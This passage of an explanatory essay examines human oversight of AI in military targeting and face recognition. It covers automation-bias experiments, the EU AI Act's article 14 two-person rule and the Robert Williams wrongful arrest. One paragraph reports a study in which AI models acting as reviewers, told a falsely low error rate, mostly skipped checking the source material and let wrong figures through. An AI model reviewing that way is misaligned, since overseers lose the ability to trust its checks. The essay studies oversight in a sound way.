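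The authors suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better performance but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The academy selects its students, and they are not assigned to it at random. Background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for which group a person belonged to. This result gives little support to the idea that an army can solve the problem with a course on AI.

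The experiment also could not test whether people wrongly trust the absence of a warning, as some Central Command staff reportedly did before the Minab strike. Participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer.

Finally, the AI was wrong half the time, which is far worse than an army would accept. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with unreliable ones. A reviewer whose software has been right 50 times in a row may check the next target less carefully than a cadet checked a picture of an aeroplane. The rates in real targeting could therefore be higher than 8.3% and 18.2%.

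### Hurried and tired reviewers

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author from Britain's defence laboratory, gave people even less time. Its 17 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a drone. As an object came into sight, a marker appeared over it, red if the AI judged it a target and blue if not. Participants had two and a half seconds to give their own verdict, and they knew the AI was imperfect.

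People were right 87% of the time when a fast AI gave the right answer, but only 50% of the time when it gave the wrong one, no better than guessing between the two buttons. With a slower AI, whose advice came after people had begun to look at the object, they were right 61% of the time when the advice was wrong. The researchers attribute the difference to the delay, which they say let people form their own impression. But the slower AI was also more accurate, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of delay and accuracy.

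Time pressure does not always make people follow bad advice more often. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of the AI-aided assessments, an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to a wrong answer. Because this is a share of all AI-aided assessments, it is comparable with the cadets' 3.9%, not their 8.3%. Time limits did not make these reversals more frequent, but they made the resulting errors larger. By contrast, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that people relied more on the machine when they had less time.

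Reviewers may find the effects of fatigue hard to notice. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 active-duty American service members who searched sonar images of the seabed for dangerous objects while staying awake for more than 24 hours. Software highlighted likely targets, sometimes wrongly, and missed some real ones. As people grew tired, they remained as accurate with the software, but their confidence matched their accuracy less well and they trusted the software less. The change in confidence matters because the navy uses operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or neutralise an object. Everyone worked without the software only while fresh, so the experiment cannot show whether it kept tired people from doing worse.

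### Remedies and how well they worked

Gaube and colleagues write that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. Tests of remedies so far have been small and their results mixed.

One popular idea is to make reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer. The drone experiment gives this some support, with 61% accuracy against 50%, subject to the doubt about the AI's accuracy. The cadets and the public all judged first, so their results cannot show whether judging first helped. It does not fully prevent errors, since the public still gave way to wrong advice in 18.2% of cases. It also takes work, because a targeting officer would have to study the photograph and the phone records without the software's score.

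Designers can also drop the recommendation and have the software help people weigh the evidence for possible answers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared this "hypothesis-driven" support with ordinary recommendations. People took 48.5 seconds per decision with hypothesis-driven support and 28.9 with recommendations, and their overall accuracy was not significantly different. People given recommendations were readier to say yes than people without AI, while hypothesis-driven support had no significant effect on this. For an officer approving air strikes, a lower threshold for saying yes could be dangerous. But at the speeds in the study, hypothesis-driven support would add nearly five and a half hours to the review of 1,000 targets, with no measured gain in accuracy.

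Many designers want the software to display its confidence. This is risky because, as the "tested" label at West Point showed, people can respond to a signal of reliability that has nothing to do with whether the advice is right. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 players in a naval war game had 30 seconds to decide how many aircraft to send on attack and defence, with a separate AI adviser for each. Half the players saw confidence scores, but with only 13 people in each group, the test could detect only a very large effect. The main finding was that after a defeat, players often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the loss. Telling officers that a strike went wrong may therefore not teach them which part of the software to distrust.

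A more direct method is to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had falsified. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They also did not always act on the errors they spotted. They revised 21% of the ratings on which the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised when it was right.

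*Monitoring Human Dependence on AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes regular drills in which trainers insert mistakes into an AI's threat reports and military operators have to find them by checking other data. If many operators missed the same mistake, the military could change its procedures, for example by adding a checklist. There is no evidence yet that these drills make people better reviewers, but they would at least measure the share of mistakes that operators catch, which no army now publishes. If the drills used a live system, someone would also need a foolproof way to withdraw the false targets before an aircraft took off.

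*Counting the Bandages* (2026) cautions that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. It also tested how reviewers behave when they are misinformed about how often a system fails, though its reviewers were AI models, not people. When the researchers told them that 3% of the drafts were wrong and the true rate was 30%, 29 of 40 reviews included no check of the source material. Reviewers who knew the true rate always checked. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the cases with the false rate and in none with the true one. Human officers may behave differently, but the result is a warning about armies that quote a reassuring error rate measured under different conditions, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender.

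The same paper suggests a rule for deciding when review is unnecessary. The number of outputs that must first pass a full check without an error is three divided by the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If that rate is 1%, about 300 outputs from the same kind of task must pass.

None of these experiments gave training to one group and withheld it from another. The evidence for training comes mainly from the cadets and from the finding by Rosbach and colleagues that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Either result could instead reflect the kind of people who become officers or stay in pathology.

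### A thousand proposed targets

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewing all 1,000 would take one officer 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each, or 167 hours at ten minutes each.

If the officer gives way to wrong advice as often as the cadets did, about eight of the 100 wrong targets will pass the review for that reason. At the public's rate, about 18 will. More could pass because the reviewer had already made the same mistake as the software. Neither rate includes these cases, since a reviewer who mistakes a grain store for an arms depot and then learns that the software agrees doesn't change their answer.

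The practice scores give a rough estimate of the number of such cases. An officer who performed like the cadets would misjudge 23 of the 100 wrong targets unaided, and one who performed like the members of the public would misjudge 48. These figures assume that the officer judges each target before seeing the software's verdict, finds targets as hard to judge as the participants found aeroplanes, and is as accurate under pressure as they were during practice.

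| Result of the review | At the cadets' rates | At the public's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets approved after giving way to the software | 8 | 18 |
| Wrong targets the reviewer had already misjudged | 23 | 48 |
| All wrong targets approved, out of 100 | 31 | 66 |
| Valid targets refused, out of 900 | about 105 | about 345 |

An officer who cannot do the software's task unaided is a poor check on it. At the cadets' rates, the review cuts the share of wrong targets on the list from 10% to just under 4%. At the public's rates, the share rises to about 11% because the reviewer rejects so many valid targets. Fewer innocent people die because the list is shorter, but removing the same number of targets at random would have spared slightly more.

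These experiments do not show how many of the 31 mistakes an officer would catch with ten minutes for each target instead of 20 seconds. The extra 161 hours would help most if the officer spent them looking for evidence that could contradict the software, such as a recent photograph or the original phone call. Rereading the same summary would probably help very little.

### When both reviewers make the same mistake

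An army might respond by requiring a second officer to approve every target. If each officer alone would approve 31 of the 100 wrong targets, and their mistakes are independent, the second would approve only 31% of the 31 that the first approved, or about ten.

Officers who look at the same file tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 wrong targets have misleading files that would fool anyone, such as an old photograph of a building that has since become a school. Each officer approves those 20, plus 11 of the other 80. The second officer then catches nearly all of the first officer's 11 but none of the 20, so 21 or 22 wrong targets get past both officers. If the officers' mistakes were unrelated, the second check would catch about twice as many, and only ten would get through.

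Baker and colleagues found something similar when they used a computer to group their drone observers into teams and combine their answers. When the fast AI was wrong, even teams of eight reached only 74% accuracy, because the AI had misled many members in the same way. With the slow AI, teams of eight reached 100%. Shared mistakes explain only part of that gap, because each person was also less accurate with the fast AI.

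The AI and the reviewer can also make mistakes on the same cases. In the aircraft experiment, the researchers chose at random when the AI would be wrong, so its errors were no more common on confusing pictures than on clear ones. Real software is more likely to fail on cases that also confuse people, such as a lorry under a tarpaulin or a man who shares a militant's name. Reviewers are then worst at catching errors in the cases where the software makes the most, so even the cadets' results may overstate how well people catch errors in practice.

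Adding a third officer with the same file would still leave the 20 misleading cases. If the second officer instead had a separate source that exposed 15 of those 20, only six or seven wrong targets would pass review.

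## Face recognition and the two-person check

European Union law already requires a second reviewer when AI is used to identify people by their faces or other physical traits. A detective with a picture of an unknown thief can have face recognition software compare it with millions of stored photographs. The software returns a "candidate list" of the most similar faces, which it can do even if the database contains no photograph of the thief. A person then has to decide whether any of the faces is the thief's. American police guidelines quoted in *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) call this review "arguably the most important" step.

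Human review ought to work better in face recognition than in targeting. A detective investigating a theft can spend days checking a match, look for other evidence, and release the suspect if the match turns out to be wrong.

### What article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes extra duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

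- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse its output;
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

A face search takes seconds, so a stop button adds little, and the power to ignore the output matters more. The line on automation bias requires only awareness, and someone can know about the bias and still rely too much on the output.

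Paragraph 5 adds the two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their physical or behavioural traits with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of identifying a burglary suspect from a security camera image. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with the chip in their passport. According to the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the gate would fall within the definition if it also checked the face against a criminal database.

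The requirement that two people check "separately" may be weaker than it seems. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Paragraph 5 does not require that the second person see different evidence or be kept from seeing the first person's answer.

### Who can skip the second check

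The two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These authorities can do the most harm with a false match. The Commission's examples of remote identification include a broadcaster searching its archive for public figures. In a country that used the exception, the broadcaster would need two people to confirm that a face belonged to a politician, while the police could act on a match in a burglary case after one person had looked at it.

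Other rules would still bind the police. Article 5 bans them from using live face recognition in public places, except to find missing people or victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in certain serious crimes. Article 26 forbids decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone if they are based solely on a match from recorded images. It also requires a court or similar authority to approve searches of recorded images, except when police are first trying to identify a suspect, which is when a search is most likely to match an innocent stranger.

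The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses it, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms. Article 14 therefore does not cover the warehouse software or a face search by an intelligence service hunting terrorists, though it may cover the same search by a police force. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice.

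Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for biometric systems, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems already in use before that date need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that installed a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before article 14 applied.

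### Passport officers and students

The rule assumes that a competent person can tell whether two photographs show the same stranger. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested this with the software that Australia's passport office used to catch people applying under false names. Participants saw a new passport photograph and the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. They had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there. Half the lists included a photograph from the applicant's previous passport, which for adults was nearly ten years old on average.

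Twenty-four passport officers who used face recognition software at work had 18 seconds to look for an applicant in each list of possible matches. They were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for untrained students and members of the public. The applicant was missing from half the lists, so always answering "not there" would have scored 50%. The officers checked an average of 60 lists a day at work, but their years of service made no difference to their accuracy.

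Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1%. They missed the right face about as often as everyone else but were less likely to pick a wrong one, which protects innocent people. The study cannot show whether training, feedback from colleagues or natural talent explains this difference. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%, so an employer would learn more from testing its staff than from counting their years of experience.

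The software also made the job harder. White and colleagues suggest that a search of a million faces finds strangers who look more like the applicant than any a researcher could pick by hand from a small collection. Better software will find the right person more often, but it may also leave people with harder decisions, because it will find closer lookalikes when that person is missing from a large database.

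The test differed from real work in several ways. Perhaps one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and people tend to miss things they rarely see, so officers may do worse at work than they did in the test. Police pictures are often much poorer than passport photographs, though detectives have more than 18 seconds. Face recognition software has also improved a good deal since 2015.

### What sways a reviewer

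Later experiments found that the software's answers also influence reviewers. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, people relied more on the algorithm's answer when masks covered the faces. They became less accurate but stayed just as confident, apparently without noticing how much they were relying on the algorithm. An officer looking at a blurred security image may also rely more on the algorithm without noticing.

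In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants played forensic examiners and compared a picture of a criminal with three candidates. The researchers had randomly attached confidence scores or biographical details, such as a record of similar crimes, to the candidates. This irrelevant information affected what participants saw and decided. A face recognition system could easily hide scores and criminal records until the reviewer has given an answer.

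Combining human and software judgments can also improve accuracy. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a test in which researchers combined one trained examiner's answers with those of the best algorithm and reached perfect accuracy, which neither achieved alone. Showing an examiner the algorithm's answer and asking for approval is different, because the examiner's judgment cannot add much if it is partly a copy of the algorithm's.

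### When a second checker helps

Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, gave 114 students a similar task with four candidates per list. The students reported a possible match 74.5% of the time when the applicant was on the list and 20.8% of the time when the applicant was not. These figures count "unsure" as a match, so a stricter standard would produce fewer false matches but also fewer true ones.

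Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the offender's photograph is in the database in only 100 of them. One checker with the students' error rates would confirm about 75 of the 100 offenders. In the other 900 searches, the same checker would wrongly confirm about 187 innocent people. As with targeting officers, a second checker helps much less if both make the same mistakes. The last row of the table assumes that the lists from 135 of those 900 searches contain a lookalike who would fool anyone.

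| Who must confirm the match | Offenders confirmed | Innocent people confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 75 | 187 | 28% |
| Two checkers with unrelated mistakes | 56 | 39 | 59% |
| Two checkers, both fooled by the 135 lookalikes | 56 | 139 | 29% |

The second checker protects about 148 innocent people if the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated, but only 48 if their mistakes are shared. With shared mistakes, the second checker also rejects 19 real offenders, so a confirmed match is hardly more reliable than before. Even with unrelated mistakes, about four in ten confirmed matches would be wrong, so a match would be a poor basis for an arrest.

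Real checkers probably fall between these cases. Balsdon and colleagues found that averaging the separate ratings of three people improved accuracy substantially, which could not happen if everyone made identical mistakes. But those people worked alone, and a colleague who hears the first checker say "I think it's him" is likely to share more of that checker's mistakes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) finds that people's success in catching false matches also depends on the algorithm and its security settings, so a police force cannot assume that another force's results apply to its own system.

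### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a thief took five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Police arrested Robert Williams for the theft in January 2020, on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters. He had been driving home from work at the time of the theft. The police held him for about 30 hours.

Several people had checked the match. An examiner at the Michigan State Police used a dim still from the shop's camera to search some 49 million photographs. Williams's old driving licence photograph came ninth on the list, and the examiner chose it as the best match. The report sent to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest.

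A detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up with five others. The witness who picked him out worked for the shop's security contractor and had never seen the thief in person. She had watched the video the still came from, so the line-up mostly repeated the computer's comparison. A line-up is a weak check on face recognition in any case, because the software has already searched millions of people for someone who resembles the offender, and an honest witness may pick that person because of the resemblance. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) studies this problem.

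A magistrate signed the warrant based on those two identifications. Nobody had asked where Williams was on the day of the theft. During questioning, he held the still beside his face to show that he was not the man in it, and a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. The police kept him in custody for several more hours. Everyone who handled the case could have stopped the arrest, but nobody asked Williams for evidence until he was in a cell, although only he had anything new to offer.

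Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Detroit settled in June 2024, paying $300,000 and accepting new rules. Police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result or a line-up that directly follows one. Before they put someone identified by face recognition in a line-up, they need independent evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit cases since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to obtain a warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

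These rules are better than a requirement for two checkers because they demand a different kind of evidence. Williams's resemblance to the thief doesn't make a phone record or a fingerprint more likely to point to him. Detroit had adopted a policy in 2019 requiring a second examiner and a supervisor to review each match. In February 2023, with that policy in place, its police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. They had again followed a face recognition lead with a line-up.

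### The cases reported since

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) cites an Innocence Project count of at least seven confirmed misidentifications in the United States, six of them of Black people. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* lists a report of more than a dozen known wrongful arrests by 2026. It also lists a new lawsuit in Florida and the case of a man whom the authorities freed 17 months after the victim had raised doubts.

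At least 3,750 state and local agencies use face recognition, but nobody publishes how many searches they run or how many arrests follow, so the error rate is unknown. The count of a dozen cases may also be too low, because a case is included only if the suspect learns that police used the technology, and courts have only begun to require police to disclose it. Some innocent people may have pleaded guilty to a minor charge without ever finding out.

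### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies. Green argues that most people cannot do the checking these policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies fail to prevent harm and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because officials can answer every objection by pointing to the person overseeing the system. If something goes wrong, that person can become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

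Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the evidence and decide whether to allow the system. A passport office that relied on the officers in the 2015 study would have failed to show that its oversight works.

Defenders of article 14 can fairly reply that European law does not rely on people alone. The Act also requires testing, accurate data and risk management, and article 14 describes human oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain despite those measures. But this does not show that oversight reduces those risks, and the Act does not clearly require anyone to measure whether it does.

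Critics could also reply that Green compares human review with an ideal, when the realistic alternative may be worse. Police without face recognition rely on eyewitnesses, whose mistakes have sent many innocent people to prison, and software can clear a suspect as well as accuse one. Demanding proof could delay a useful system for years. This is a good reason to compare each new system with existing practice, which Green's proposal allows. The proof need not take long. White and colleagues tested 31 passport staff in sessions of about 40 minutes, and suggest adding known matches to everyday work to measure errors on the job.

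A person in the process can also listen to an explanation, show mercy or answer for a decision in court, none of which an accuracy score measures. Green's argument is weakest here, because a reviewer who is poor at comparing faces may still be good at checking an alibi. But only the suspect can offer an alibi, and none of the checks in article 14 gives them a chance to do so.

### Review that the suspect can start

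Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system, not the person the decision affects. Human rights law starts from the affected person, who has rights to privacy and to an effective remedy. These rights bind the United States too, because it has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

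The two-person check does little for privacy because it begins after the software has searched everyone's photographs, including those of millions of drivers whom nobody suspects. To protect them, someone must decide before the search whether the crime justifies it and which databases the police may use. The people searched also cannot rely on promises between a government and its suppliers, such as the surveillance limits in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, because they are not parties to such contracts.

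To get a remedy, a suspect needs to know that police used face recognition, and to see the original image, the candidate list and the reasons for choosing one face. The suspect also needs quick access to someone who took no part in the match and has the power to order a release. Williams had none of this on the night of his arrest. His lawsuit brought a real remedy more than four years later, while Woodruff sued and lost.

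Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to a regulator about a breach. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, though other laws can restrict this right. Neither article guarantees that somebody will look at the decision again.

EU data protection law gives people a right to request human intervention, but mainly when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. Two officers who glance at a match and approve it could deprive the suspect of that right, because the police can argue that people made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A suspect might use the same reasoning against a police force that almost always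 follows its software, but would need to know how often officers had disagreed with the software.
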